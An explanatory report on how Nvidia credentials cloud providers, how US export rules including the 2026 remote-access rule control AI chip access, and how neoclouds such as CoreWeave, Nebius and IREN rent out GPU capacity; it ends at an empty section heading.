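# How chip makers certify cloud providers and how access to AI computing power is controlled

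## Who handles an AI chip between its maker and its user?

An AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU). The best-known maker is the American company Nvidia. Most people who use its chips rent time on them from a cloud provider, a company that buys the hardware, runs it in a data center and sells access over the internet. Chip makers and governments both exert some control over this trade. Chip makers certify cloud providers by admitting some of them to partner programs and checking how they build their clusters (groups of servers that work together as one machine). Governments, especially that of the United States, restrict who may buy the chips and, since November 2026, who may use them remotely. Both kinds of control depend on the many intermediaries between chip maker and user.

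### From designer to tenant

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to make them. In its annual report for fiscal year 2026, which ended in January, Nvidia (2026) names TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea as its foundries, the factories that build circuits onto silicon wafers. Memory comes from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package its products. Most of this work happens in Asia, though Nvidia has begun production in Arizona and Texas.

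The H100 is a 2022 chip that people still use as a yardstick in arguments about export controls. TSMC makes it on a process called 4N and fits 80 billion transistors on it, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100*, a reference page for users of its cluster. After packaging, the chip goes into a server. Some server makers are original equipment manufacturers (OEMs), such as Dell, which sell machines under their own brand. Others are original design manufacturers (ODMs), which build machines for other companies to brand or run.

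The route varies from here. A large cloud company can buy from Nvidia directly. A smaller buyer may go through a distributor, which supplies resellers under Nvidia's partner program, and then through a "solution provider", a reseller that may integrate the equipment before delivering it to the end customer. If that customer is a cloud provider, it installs the server and rents it to a tenant. The tenant may be a laboratory training a model or another cloud company that rents capacity in bulk and resells it in smaller pieces. When the capacity is resold, the person using the chip has no contract with its owner.

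The usual arrangement at each stage is as follows, although lenders and leasing companies can complicate the question of ownership.

| Stage | Who owns the chip | Who houses it | Who operates it | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication and packaging | Nvidia or its contractors | Foundry, then assembler | Nobody yet | Nobody yet |
| Server assembly | Server maker | Server maker | Server maker, for tests | Nobody yet |
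| Distribution | Distributor or reseller | A warehouse | Nobody yet | Nobody yet |
| Cloud provider in its own building | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Tenant, or the provider itself |
| Cloud provider in rented space | Cloud provider | Colocation company | Cloud provider | Tenant |
| Capacity rented out a second time | Cloud provider | Cloud provider or colocation company | Cloud provider, sometimes with the reseller | The reseller's customer |

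### Who runs the data center

Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies. Microsoft, for example, rents out storage, databases, ordinary computing and AI chips through its Azure service, and uses much of the hardware for its own products. Several hyperscalers also design chips, which makes them awkward customers for a chip maker. Nvidia's annual report lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet among its competitors.

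A neocloud is a cloud company whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave is the standard example, and others include Nebius and Nscale. Neoclouds no longer get new hardware last. When Nvidia reported its results in August 2026, it named CoreWeave and Nebius, along with Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle, as companies already running racks of its newest platform, Vera Rubin.

Colocation companies supply the building, power and cooling, and their customers bring the computers. One such company is Switch, a Nevada firm that Nvidia lists among the supporters of its data center designs. In its partner program, Nvidia calls these firms "data center partners" and describes their product as rack-ready space.

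An Nvidia Cloud Partner (NCP) is a provider of hosted services that Nvidia has admitted to its program. The supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood has heard people use the term more loosely, as another word for neocloud.

Each of these companies has different information that matters for controlling access. A colocation company can check in person that a rack is still there, but it normally has no login to the machines and cannot tell whose job is running on them. The cloud provider has the accounts, invoices and usage records, but if its tenant is a reseller, those records may not identify the reseller's customers.

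### Why the seller loses sight of the chip

Many of Nvidia's direct customers are manufacturers and distributors, so its invoices often show who built or traded a server but not who will run it. In *Segment Information*, a note to its fiscal 2026 accounts, Nvidia estimates that 76% of data center revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers was attributable to end customers based in the United States and Europe. The estimate doesn't cover where those customers put their servers, and a company based in California may well put them in Norway or Malaysia.

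Nvidia knows something about who uses its chips, because its engineers help cloud providers plan their hardware and software before a purchase, and customers come back for support afterwards. A buyer of ten thousand chips is hard to overlook. Nvidia knows least about a few dozen servers that have passed through a distributor and a couple of resellers, and this kind of route suits diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a user or place that the export rules do not allow. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, describes persistent efforts by Chinese and other entities to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

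The same officials found that the trouble can start before the first sale. A foundry works from someone else's design, and its contract may forbid it to analyze the design file. Another company may do the final packaging and combine a piece of silicon that appears to be within the limits with others to make a chip that exceeds them. So a foundry may not know what it is making or who it is for.

Renting makes a chip's users even harder to track, because they can change without a sale. A server may stay in the same rack for five years while hundreds of customers rent it, and none of those rentals produces a customs declaration.

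### The minimum of export law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules for commercial goods, software and technology that may also have military uses. Its main tool is the license, which permits a transaction that the rules otherwise forbid. Whether a seller needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

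US export controls cover three kinds of transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner, such as sending a server full of H100s from Texas to Malaysia. The term also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A reexport, as defined in CustomsMobile's copy of *§ 734.14*, is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, such as when the Malaysian buyer sends the server on to China. An in-country transfer is a change in the end use or end user of an item within a single foreign country, such as when the buyer sells the server to another company in Malaysia.

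A server may also travel from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States. The regulations can still apply to it, because they cover foreign-made chips that are the "direct product" of certain US technology or software, or that are made in plants that are themselves such a product. The rules can extend this far in practice because, according to BIS, it is extremely difficult to make chips above the control thresholds without US technology, software and tools.

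Two lists determine the outcome in many cases. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the group includes China, which for export purposes includes Hong Kong. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules name it separately. The Entity List names organizations, in any country, to which nobody may send US-controlled goods without a license. In January 2025, for instance, BIS added sixteen entities, two of them in Singapore, in an action aimed at chip production.

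A seller of AI chips needs a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country such as China, even when the buyer is located elsewhere, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains. A sale to the Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company therefore requires a license.

Much then depends on what the seller knew, and the legal meaning of "knowledge" is wider than the everyday one. According to the EAR definition quoted by NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law school blog, it covers both certainty and awareness of a "high probability" that a circumstance exists or will arise. Investigators may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts. A distributor that has good reason to think a shipment is bound for a prohibited buyer therefore cannot avoid liability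 by not asking. When a warning sign appears, which BIS calls a red flag, the seller has to inquire into the end use, the end user and the final destination. If doubts remain, BIS expects the seller to ask for advice or apply for a license.

### Where the chip is, and who uses it

This vocabulary was first used for goods, whose recipient can usually be treated as the user. A glossary from the University of Arkansas at Little Rock defines the end user in export control as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item, and excludes forwarding agents and intermediaries. That definition works for a machine tool, but in cloud computing the provider receives the chip and the tenant uses it, so each meets only half of the definition.

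Remote access means using chips in another company's data center without receiving the hardware. For example, a company in Shanghai might rent an H100 that a Malaysian company owns and keeps in a data center in Malaysia. The Shanghai company could not have bought the chip without a US license, but the sale to the Malaysian company may have been lawful, and the rental sends only data across a border.

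BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user. The law firm WilmerHale's alert *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the bureau's November 2026 rule a significant exception to that advice. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says that before the rule, companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent them in neighboring countries.

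A chip may also be in China lawfully, under a license, and still serve someone whom the US government wants to exclude. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register therefore includes, among its conditions for such licenses, a requirement that the recipient run rigorous know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is, to keep unauthorized parties from reaching the chips remotely. A customs inspector, or a device that reports a chip's location, can help establish where the chip is but cannot identify the customer renting it.

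### How the rules measure computing power

The rules also need a way to decide which chips are powerful enough to control. BIS uses a number it calls total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula doubles this rate because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the figure that a datasheet gives as TOPS or teraFLOPS. The formula then multiplies that figure by the bit length, which is the size of the input numbers being multiplied. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by the length makes the figures for different formats roughly comparable.

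Where a chip has several formats, the one with the highest TPP counts. The regulation also takes the rate for dense matrices. This matters because manufacturers like to advertise the rate with "sparsity", a mode in which the chip saves work by skipping zeros. On its product page Nvidia gives the H100 SXM, the version for large servers, 3,958 teraFLOPS at 8 bits and 1,979 at 16 bits. Both figures assume sparsity, and the Tübingen page confirms that the values without it are half as large. The calculation is then:

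| Format | Dense teraFLOPS | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (FP8) | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| 64-bit (FP64 Tensor Core) | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |

The H100 therefore has a TPP of about 15,800. Copying the advertised 8-bit figure straight into the formula would give 31,664, twice the correct answer. The 64-bit row shows why the highest value has to count. One of the regulation's thresholds is a TPP of 4,800. The H100 exceeds it more than three times over, but would fall below it if only 64-bit performance, the traditional concern of scientific computing, counted.

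An H100's TPP depends on the version. The same arithmetic gives 13,364 for the H100 NVL and 12,104 for the PCIe card. TPP is also a theoretical maximum, based on the highest rate the manufacturer claims for the chip, and real workloads run slower.

TPP is convenient for regulators because it can be added across chips. Under the regulations, in CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy, license applicants must sum the TPP of every chip in the item. A server with eight H100s has a total of 126,656. The remote-access rule of November 2026 applies the same unit to entire data centers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million.

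## What must a cloud provider do to be certified by a chip maker?

As of early December 2026, Nvidia has four separate credentials for cloud providers rather than a single certificate. They are based on a partner program, a blueprint for clusters, validation of software for operating clusters, and a performance test. A provider can have one without the others.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who tests | What the provider gains | Are the criteria public? |
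|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP status | The company and its business | Nvidia decides whom to admit | Endorsement, support and, reportedly, preferred access to chips | Only in outline |
| Reference architecture | The design of a cluster | Nvidia tests the design | Faster construction and, for a few, a further title | The main components are |
| AI Cloud Ready | Software for running a cloud | An automated suite, with joint review of the results | A choice of validated software | Yes, including test code |
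| Exemplar Cloud | Speed on real AI workloads | The provider runs the benchmarks and Nvidia checks the logs | A performance label and help with tuning | The benchmarks and the pass mark are |

### Joining the partner network

Hosted services must be the main business of an Nvidia Cloud Partner (NCP), but Nvidia's program page lists no minimum number of chips, uptime requirement or technical test. Some types of partner can rise from Registered to Preferred and then to Elite, and the goals at the Preferred level include training and revenue. In its program brochure, Nvidia also promises benefits to partners who grow revenue and win new customers. A high rank may therefore reflect how much business a company brings in, and may not help customers much when they compare clusters.

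The status brings Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. While chips are scarce, preferred access is probably the more valuable benefit, and it gives Nvidia leverage over anyone who wants it. Nvidia has reportedly used that leverage to make new applicants in Southeast Asia enroll in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data center chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports a later announcement that all neoclouds outside the United States must deploy the service, which is a more specific condition than any on the program page.

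### The blueprint

A reference architecture is the chip maker's blueprint for building a cluster from its hardware. Providers want one because the many servers used to train a large model constantly exchange results, so one slow connection can hold up all of them, even if the servers themselves are good.

*NVIDIA Unveils Reference Architecture for AI Cloud Providers* describes the components of Nvidia's blueprint for cloud providers. The servers come from Nvidia and its manufacturing partners, and the storage comes from suppliers that Nvidia has certified. One network carries traffic among the GPU servers (east-west traffic), and another carries traffic between the servers and everything outside the cluster (north-south traffic). The blueprint also includes management tools and Nvidia's software for building and serving AI models. Most of the named components are Nvidia products, so a provider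 that follows the design closely will buy much more than GPUs from Nvidia.

In return, Nvidia's specialists can install the cluster, the parts should work together, and the provider can call on Nvidia's experts when something goes wrong. Nvidia tunes and benchmarks the design, which gives a buyer some confidence in it, but a particular cluster may still depart from the design or contain mistakes.

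In October 2024 Nvidia created a further title, Reference Platform NCP, for selected partners that run large clusters built in coordination with Nvidia. It is now an invitation-only "specialization" within the partner program. Partners must follow the tested design to hold this title, but it isn't clear that an ordinary NCP has to follow it strictly.

### Software from other companies

A cloud provider also needs software to create accounts, assign machines, isolate customers from one another and deal with failed hardware. Some providers write their own and others buy it from independent software vendors. AI Cloud Ready is Nvidia's scheme for checking such software before a provider relies on it.

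According to its AI Cloud Ready page, Nvidia assesses products against a software reference guide. The guide sets out what the software must do in networking, computing, orchestration (assigning jobs to machines) and the AI platform on top, but doesn't prescribe particular technologies. An automated test suite, which Nvidia publishes on the code-sharing site GitHub, checks these functions. Nvidia and its partner then review the results together.

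In Nvidia's catalog of cloud software, the initiative validates software vendors' products for use on NCPs' clusters. The vendor, rather than the cloud provider that buys its product, therefore often earns the validation. A provider could still configure a validated product badly.

### What Nvidia demands as a customer

*NVIDIA Requirements for AI Clouds* is the most detailed public list of what Nvidia expects from a cloud provider. Nvidia (2026) has issued four versions, from 2.1 in February to 2.4 on September 1. In February, Nvidia presented it as a set of standards for Nvidia Cloud Partners (NCPs) operating Nvidia-based clouds in general. Version 2.2, from April, narrowed this to partners that rent GPU capacity to Nvidia for its DGX Cloud service. For other providers, the document is a reference. A partner that meets the service levels may be considered for Nvidia's business, but nothing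 in the April or September text makes meeting them a condition of becoming an NCP.

It is still useful as a record of what an expert customer with a lot of bargaining power asks for.

**Uptime.** Both versions set a target of 99.95% for the control plane of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. That allows about 22 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. The April version has several storage figures, from 99% to 99.99%. In September Nvidia replaced them with a single target of 99.9%, which allows about 43 minutes a month, and specified that a request that stalls for over a minute counts against the provider. In a critical outage, a qualified person has to take charge within 15 minutes, and an automated reply doesn't count. The document has no general uptime figure for the GPU servers themselves, which many tenants would look for first. Where Nvidia specifies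 no target, the partner proposes one.

**Provisioning.** Nvidia wants to create, restart and release machines through a programming interface. It rejects handovers by phone, Slack or email because a new cluster may arrive a few racks at a time, every week or more often. The April version also requires the interface to be ready 12 weeks before the GPUs arrive, and ordinary CPU machines for development to be ready six weeks before. Nvidia wants access to machines for copying data about two weeks before the GPUs arrive, so that the data is in place when the expensive chips start running.

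The provider must prevent each tenant from reaching or observing other tenants or the small management computer inside each server. This computer can restart or reconfigure the server independently of its operating system. Anyone who gained control of it could bypass much of the server's other security, so Nvidia requires a separate, restricted network for it. Before giving a server to a new tenant, the provider must destroy the encryption keys for all data drives, wipe the GPU memory and reset the security chip.

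Firmware is the low-level software stored in a server's components. A tenant who controls a whole physical machine might be able to alter it, and the change could survive a wipe of the drives and affect the next tenant. Nvidia therefore requires partners to return all firmware to a known good state between tenants. In April it added two safeguards. The firmware must carry a cryptographic signature, which shows that nobody has changed it since the maker signed it. It must also pass attestation when the machine starts, which means the hardware produces a signed report on the firmware that another system can check.

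Partners must deliver **telemetry**, the measurements and logs from their machines, to DGX Cloud within 120 seconds. The September version applies that limit to at least 99.95% of the required records. The data includes faults in the links between GPUs, storage delays and records of which network addresses exchange traffic. Getting it this quickly lets engineers find a failing link before it has slowed a job for hours. The requirement applies to capacity that Nvidia rents from the partner, so it doesn't give Nvidia a general view of what the partner's other customers are doing.

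In September Nvidia added a long chapter on daily operations. For example, high-risk actions by the provider's staff now require two authorized people, and a partner must report a confirmed breach within 24 hours.

Nvidia can automatically test only some of its requirements. In the April version, 12 of the 118 numbered requirements are linked to a test in the public suite, but none of the 22 in the chapter on security and identity are. Nvidia marked 11 of those 22 as untestable or outside its current testing plans, and the other 11 as wholly or partly still to be added to the roadmap. The suite does list tests of tenant isolation, but under networking. Nvidia has been adding tests since then. Where it has no clear way to test a requirement, it relies on what it calls "a self-grading process and review".

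### The Exemplar test

Exemplar Cloud has a much firmer pass mark. Nvidia launched the label in May 2025 in *Announcing NVIDIA Exemplar Clouds for Benchmarking AI Cloud Infrastructure*, arguing that buyers could hardly tell in advance whether a cloud would perform as advertised. The label began with NCPs, but large general clouds have since earned it too. *Azure Recognized as an NVIDIA Cloud Exemplar* (Aznar, 2026) announced Microsoft's in February.

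The provider runs every workload in the latest release of Nvidia's benchmarks on a uniform cluster, typically of 512 GPUs, and submits the results. To pass, it must come within 5% of a performance target that Nvidia supplies. Partners that sell capacity to Nvidia should meet the target again on every block of machines they hand over.

The British neocloud Nscale has described how it earned Nvidia's Exemplar Cloud status (Chowdhury, 2026, *Nscale achieves NVIDIA Exemplar Cloud status on NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*). In June 2026, it ran 14 training configurations at a data center in Iceland, using open models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 and four number formats. Nvidia asks for three complete sets of runs and counts the fastest. Nscale did eight sets, spread over all 64 racks in the deployment, and sent the training logs to Nvidia. It reports that Nvidia validated the logs and that all 112 runs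 passed.

The basic label is weaker than it sounds because only the fastest set counts. A provider could pass with one good set and two mediocre ones, but a tenant would get the cluster's usual performance. Nscale's extra runs are better evidence than the required minimum, though Nscale reported them itself.

Each award also applies to a particular system. Oracle first earned the label for Nvidia's HGX B200 servers and later for its GB200 NVL72 racks. Nebius has it for training on two generations of chips. A company that advertises itself as an Exemplar Cloud may rent out older or newer machines that were never tested for the label.

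### How identical hardware ends up slower

Clusters made of the same parts can still miss the 5% margin. In a post on debugging, *NVIDIA Exemplar Cloud*, Nvidia's engineers report that they routinely see gaps of 8% to 12% between partners' clusters and the reference design. In their four case studies, they trace such gaps to how the machines were set up.

Training on one cluster of H100 chips ran 12% slower than the reference. A setting in the servers' firmware stopped idle processor cores from going into deep sleep, so they drew power that the busy cores feeding work to the GPUs needed to reach full speed. Those busy cores ran at 3.0 gigahertz instead of 3.8. Background tasks were also competing with the training job for the same cores. Fixing the sleep setting recovered about 4%, and further changes reduced the gap to 3%.

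Another partner ran its newer GB200 machines as virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share the physical hardware. A conventional Llama model trained within 3% of the reference speed, but DeepSeek-V3, which sends the GPU many small tasks, took 12% to 14% longer per step. A provider that tested only the Llama model would have missed the problem. The engineers found that one function, which passed memory-management commands through a single queue, was using 24% of the host processor's cycles. They closed most of the gap by giving the virtual machine its own route to the hardware.

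A problem on one GB300 cluster helps explain why the test has a minimum size. Individual servers looked healthy, but training on 512 GPUs missed the reference performance by 31% because the machines spent too long exchanging data. Raising the number of parallel channels per network connection from one to four fixed the problem. On Nvidia's reference cluster, the same change cut the time for a training step from about 1.09 seconds to 0.83.

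The fourth fault produced no error message. The machine had a file describing the network's layout, but nobody had made it available inside the container, the sealed software package in which the training job ran. The communication software inferred the layout instead, and throughput was 13% to 53% below the reference, although tests outside the container gave normal results.

Nvidia chose these cases and found and fixed the faults with its own tools, so they also serve as advertising for its help. They don't show how common each problem is, but they make it plausible that a provider with the right chips can deliver much less computing power than a customer expects.

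### What a 10% gap costs

The effect on a training run follows from simple arithmetic. If a run would take time T on the reference cluster, and the rented cluster's throughput falls short by a fraction g, then:

actual time = T / (1 − g)

A 10% shortfall makes the run about 11% longer, because the GPUs do only nine tenths of the work each hour. If instead each training step takes 10% longer, the run is 10% longer. For example, a job might occupy 512 GPUs for 30 days at the reference speed, at an illustrative rent of $3 per GPU-hour.

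| Throughput compared with the reference | Length of run | GPU-hours | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30.0 days | 368,640 | none |
| 95%, the Exemplar pass mark | 31.6 days | 388,042 | $58,206 |
| 90% | 33.3 days | 409,600 | $122,880 |

The tenant of the 90% cluster waits more than three extra days and pays for 40,960 more GPU-hours. With 16,384 GPUs over the same period, the extra cost would be about $3.9 million. At the same rent, even a cluster that barely passes the Exemplar test costs 5.3% more to use than the reference.

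This calculation assumes that both providers charge the same rent and that nothing breaks. If the slower provider charges more than 10% less, the job costs less there, although it finishes later. On a run of several weeks, failed chips and restarts from saved progress can add days, so a provider that spots bad hardware quickly may be the better choice even if its cluster is slightly slower when everything works.

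### Ratings from outside

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells subscriptions to its analysis of the chip industry, covers more of these questions in its ClusterMAX ratings. In the third edition, *ClusterMAX 3.0*, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (September 2026) report on tests of computing, networking, storage, monitoring and customer support. They also consider reliability, price and security. These criteria are closer to what a tenant experiences than training benchmarks are, and assessing some of them, such as the quality of support, involves judgment.

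The ratings grew from roughly two dozen providers in the first edition, in early 2025, to 84 in the second, later that year, according to a CoreWeave press release. CoreWeave is the only company to have received the top rating, Platinum, in all three editions. Its release quotes praise from the founder of SemiAnalysis and ends with a pitch for its own services, so providers also use independent ratings as advertising.

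An outside rating has another advantage for customers who are open to more than one kind of chip. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in data center GPUs, also works with cloud providers. Exemplar status can't help a customer judge a cluster of AMD chips, because its targets come from Nvidia's own reference systems. A badge from AMD wouldn't show how that cluster compares with one built on Nvidia hardware either. Somebody has to run the same job on both and compare how long it takes and what it costs.

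### What a badge is evidence of

Exemplar status is good evidence that a provider's engineers got a certain type of cluster to run certain training jobs at nearly the speed Nvidia expects. NCP status by itself is much weaker evidence of speed, because its published definition contains no performance test.

The published tests behind the labels don't fully support the claims made about security. When Nvidia launched the Exemplar program in 2025, it planned to also evaluate resiliency, user access and security. Nvidia's current page for the program still lists security and reliability among its concerns, and Chowdhury writes that the award recognizes both. But the published pass mark is a performance figure, and the tests Chowdhury describes are all training runs, so a cluster with a badly protected management network could still do well on them. Nanos and colleagues looked for such weaknesses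 by probing neoclouds' security practices. After they published some anecdotes, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned that neoclouds have "limited cybersecurity".

Under the requirements document, a partner selling capacity to Nvidia needs a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines the company's security controls. Nvidia accepts a Type 1 report, which covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months.

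The document barely covers legal compliance, and it includes no know-your-customer or export license check. The closest requirement is that partners be able to import lists of network addresses linked to threats or embargoed places, so that they can filter traffic. Such filtering wouldn't catch a customer who connects through an address in another country, or a subsidiary whose parent company is in China. A provider could pass every benchmark while renting its machines to an organization on the Entity List.

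Nvidia also has financial interests in the companies it certifies. It sells them chips and rents capacity from some of them. Nebius lists a $2 billion strategic investment among its milestones with Nvidia. In July 2026, Nvidia introduced a program in which it commits to rent part of a new data center and guarantees the operator a minimum revenue. In exchange, it takes a share of the revenue above that minimum, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. The commitments had reached $36 billion. Nvidia therefore earns more when customers trust these clouds and rent their capacity.

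Nvidia has some reasons to want strict testing. When it rents a slow cluster, it pays for the lost time, and poorly run clouds make its chips look bad. But as Nvidia and Nscale describe the Exemplar process, no outside auditor checks the results. The provider produces them, and Nvidia, which wants the provider to succeed, approves them.

The best safeguard is that the benchmarks are public. A customer planning a large contract can rent 512 GPUs for a short trial, run the same workloads and see whether the speed holds up on an ordinary day. The customer has no similar way to find out who the provider's other tenants are.

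## What do certified cloud providers do with the chips?

Certified providers sell GPU capacity in four main forms: whole machines, virtual machines, managed clusters, and inference (running a finished model) priced by the token. The form determines how much the tenant controls and how much of the tenant's work the provider can see.

### What a tenant can rent

A tenant that rents a whole machine, called bare metal, installs its own operating system, drivers and programs. The provider controls the building, the network, the firmware and the server's management computer. It normally sees the machine only from outside, where it can measure power draw, spot faults and record which network addresses the machine exchanges data with. It may also see error messages. When Nvidia itself rents capacity from partners, it wants them to keep at least a month of output from the serial console, a text channel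 on which a server prints its startup messages.

In a virtual machine, the provider's software, called a hypervisor, sits between the tenant's operating system and the hardware. The tenant still chooses what to install, but the provider can pause or copy the whole virtual machine and could in principle read its memory unless the hardware encrypts it. Some providers don't use a hypervisor. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, its managed clusters run without one to improve speed, and separate chips called data processing units keep the tenants apart.

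In a managed cluster, the provider also runs the software, usually Kubernetes, that assigns jobs to machines. The tenant packages its programs in containers and submits them. A customer that buys inference sends prompts to a model without dealing with the machines, and pays for each token, a fragment of text, often a word or part of one.

| Product | What the tenant controls | What the provider controls | What the provider could see |
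|---|---|---|---|
| Whole machine | Operating system, programs and data | Hardware, firmware and network | Power use, faults and traffic patterns |
| Virtual machine | The same, inside the virtual machine | Hardware, network and hypervisor | Also the memory, unless it is encrypted |
| Managed cluster | Containers, models and data | Hardware, network and Kubernetes | Also the names, sizes and timing of jobs |
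| Inference by the token | Prompts and a few settings | The model and everything beneath it | Prompts, answers and account details |

The last column covers what is technically possible. A contract may forbid the provider to look at much of it.

### Nvidia's division of duties

A company can sell tokens without owning any chips by renting a managed cluster from a cloud provider and running models on it. In Nvidia's *Inference Provider Platform Requirements on GB300 NVL72 for NCPs*, the cloud provider is the "operator" and the inference company is the "tenant". The document covers only bare-metal clusters of one type of rack, but it divides the work between the two companies in unusual detail.

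| Task | Operator (cloud provider) | Tenant (inference company) |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and management computers | Owns | Has no role |
| Kubernetes control plane | Installs, runs and upgrades | Uses |
| Placing jobs on machines | Publishes a map of the cluster | Decides which job runs where |
| Serving models to customers | Supplies machines, storage and network | Owns the software and decides how many copies run |
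| Dealing with a failing GPU | Restarts or replaces the machine | Detects the fault and moves work away |

The operator must give each tenant its own cluster in each region, and Nvidia recommends that tenants not share machines. The operator must also keep a live record of every GPU, including its location, health, software versions and current workload. A job label might be enough to describe the workload, so the operator could know that a GPU is running a tenant's inference service without knowing which model it is running or for whom.

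Other parts of the design affect how much of the data the operator could read. The operator must encrypt each tenant's stored data with separate keys and let tenants supply their own. But Nvidia recommends that the operator's equipment at the edge of the network decrypt incoming web traffic. Prompts would then pass through that equipment in readable form unless the inference company adds another layer of encryption. The accounts that might identify the senders still belong to the inference company.

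### Long contracts with a few large customers

Large customers tend to rent for years at a time. Most of CoreWeave's revenue comes from committed contracts, generally on "take-or-pay" terms, which oblige the customer to pay for the agreed capacity even if it doesn't use it. At the end of 2025, these contracts averaged about five years, weighted by size. CoreWeave's revenue grew from $229 million in 2023 to $5.1 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave (2026) reported $3.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

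CoreWeave got more than half of its $1.9 billion in 2024 revenue from a single customer, according to Garfinkle (2025) in *AI startup CoreWeave files for 2025's first big tech IPO*. One customer also accounted for 85% of its backlog, the revenue it expects from signed contracts, at the start of 2025, but none accounted for more than 35% at the end of the year. Even so, 35% of the backlog was then $23 billion, more than four times the company's 2025 revenue. CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026) lists Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among its customers. By September 2026 the backlog had reached $132.5 billion.

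IREN, a former Bitcoin miner that has earned Exemplar status for its GB300 racks, is at an earlier stage. Its AI cloud brought in $200 million between July and September 2026. Microsoft accounts for $9.6 billion, or 47%, of IREN's $20.3 billion backlog, according to AktienCheck's *IREN Aktie* (2026). Boursorama's *IREN dépasse les attentes grâce à la forte croissance de son cloud* reports that IREN has 15 customers, including Nvidia.

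About $65 million of IREN's AI revenue that quarter came from leases, including one for a data hall that Microsoft accepted in August, according to *IREN-Aktie springt zweistellig hoch* (2026). Accounting rules generally treat a contract as a lease when the customer controls how a particular asset is used, so the classification suggests that Microsoft, rather than IREN, decides what those machines do. Microsoft also asked for a change to the network design, and IREN's target of $4 billion in annualized revenue slipped from December to January or February.

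Nebius has a broader mix of products. In 2025 it signed a five-year contract with Meta worth about $3 billion, after a larger one with Microsoft, according to Techzine's *Nebius hits 355 percent growth and signs AI deal with Meta*. It has since added multiyear agreements with software companies such as Databricks and Snowflake. Zacks' *NBIS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates on AI Cloud Growth, Asset-Light Gains* (2026) reports that Nebius's inference service, Token Factory, is approaching annualized revenue of several hundred million dollars. That is a small part of the company's $6.4 billion, so selling tokens is still a much smaller business than renting out machines.

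Nebius reported $981 million in revenue for the third quarter of 2026. About a third was nonrecurring income from a newer arrangement in which partners pay for the computing capacity and Nebius supplies the design and cloud platform. Under this arrangement, one company may own the chips while Nebius operates them for another company.

Long contracts also lock in old prices. Microsoft's five-year contract with IREN is worth about $9.7 billion, according to AktienCheck, and covers four halls of 50 megawatts each. That works out at about $9.7 million a year per megawatt. In August 2026, IREN (2026) said its recent three-year contracts were bringing in more than $20 million per megawatt. The newer deals may involve more expensive chips, so scarcity probably explains only part of the difference.

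### Short rentals and Nvidia's marketplace

Customers can also rent by the hour without a commitment. This suits a startup testing a model or a company with a brief surge in demand, but the price can change quickly. CoreWeave raised prices across its products by 25% in July 2026 and by another 10% later that quarter, according to IBTimes AU's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). A customer that paid both increases would have paid 37.5% more for the same usage.

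Nvidia has tried to bring such rentals together in one place. In May 2025, it announced DGX Cloud Lepton, a software platform with a marketplace for GPU capacity (Nvidia, 2025). CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and seven other partners were to offer tens of thousands of GPUs there, for short or long periods. Developers could choose a region and buy from the participating clouds, or connect clusters they already had. They could use the same tools to train and run models on any of these clouds or clusters.

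Nvidia said in 2025 that customers on the Lepton marketplace buy directly from the cloud provider rather than from a reseller. The provider should therefore be able to learn who its customer is, although that customer may have customers of its own.

Lepton appears to have continued in much the same form until at least mid-2026. In July, Nvidia's product page still described a marketplace of cloud partners, though this is weak evidence that many customers use it. In January, Nvidia had removed information about the early access program from its introduction to the service, which could mean that it had opened Lepton more widely or that it had closed the program.

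### Nvidia as a tenant

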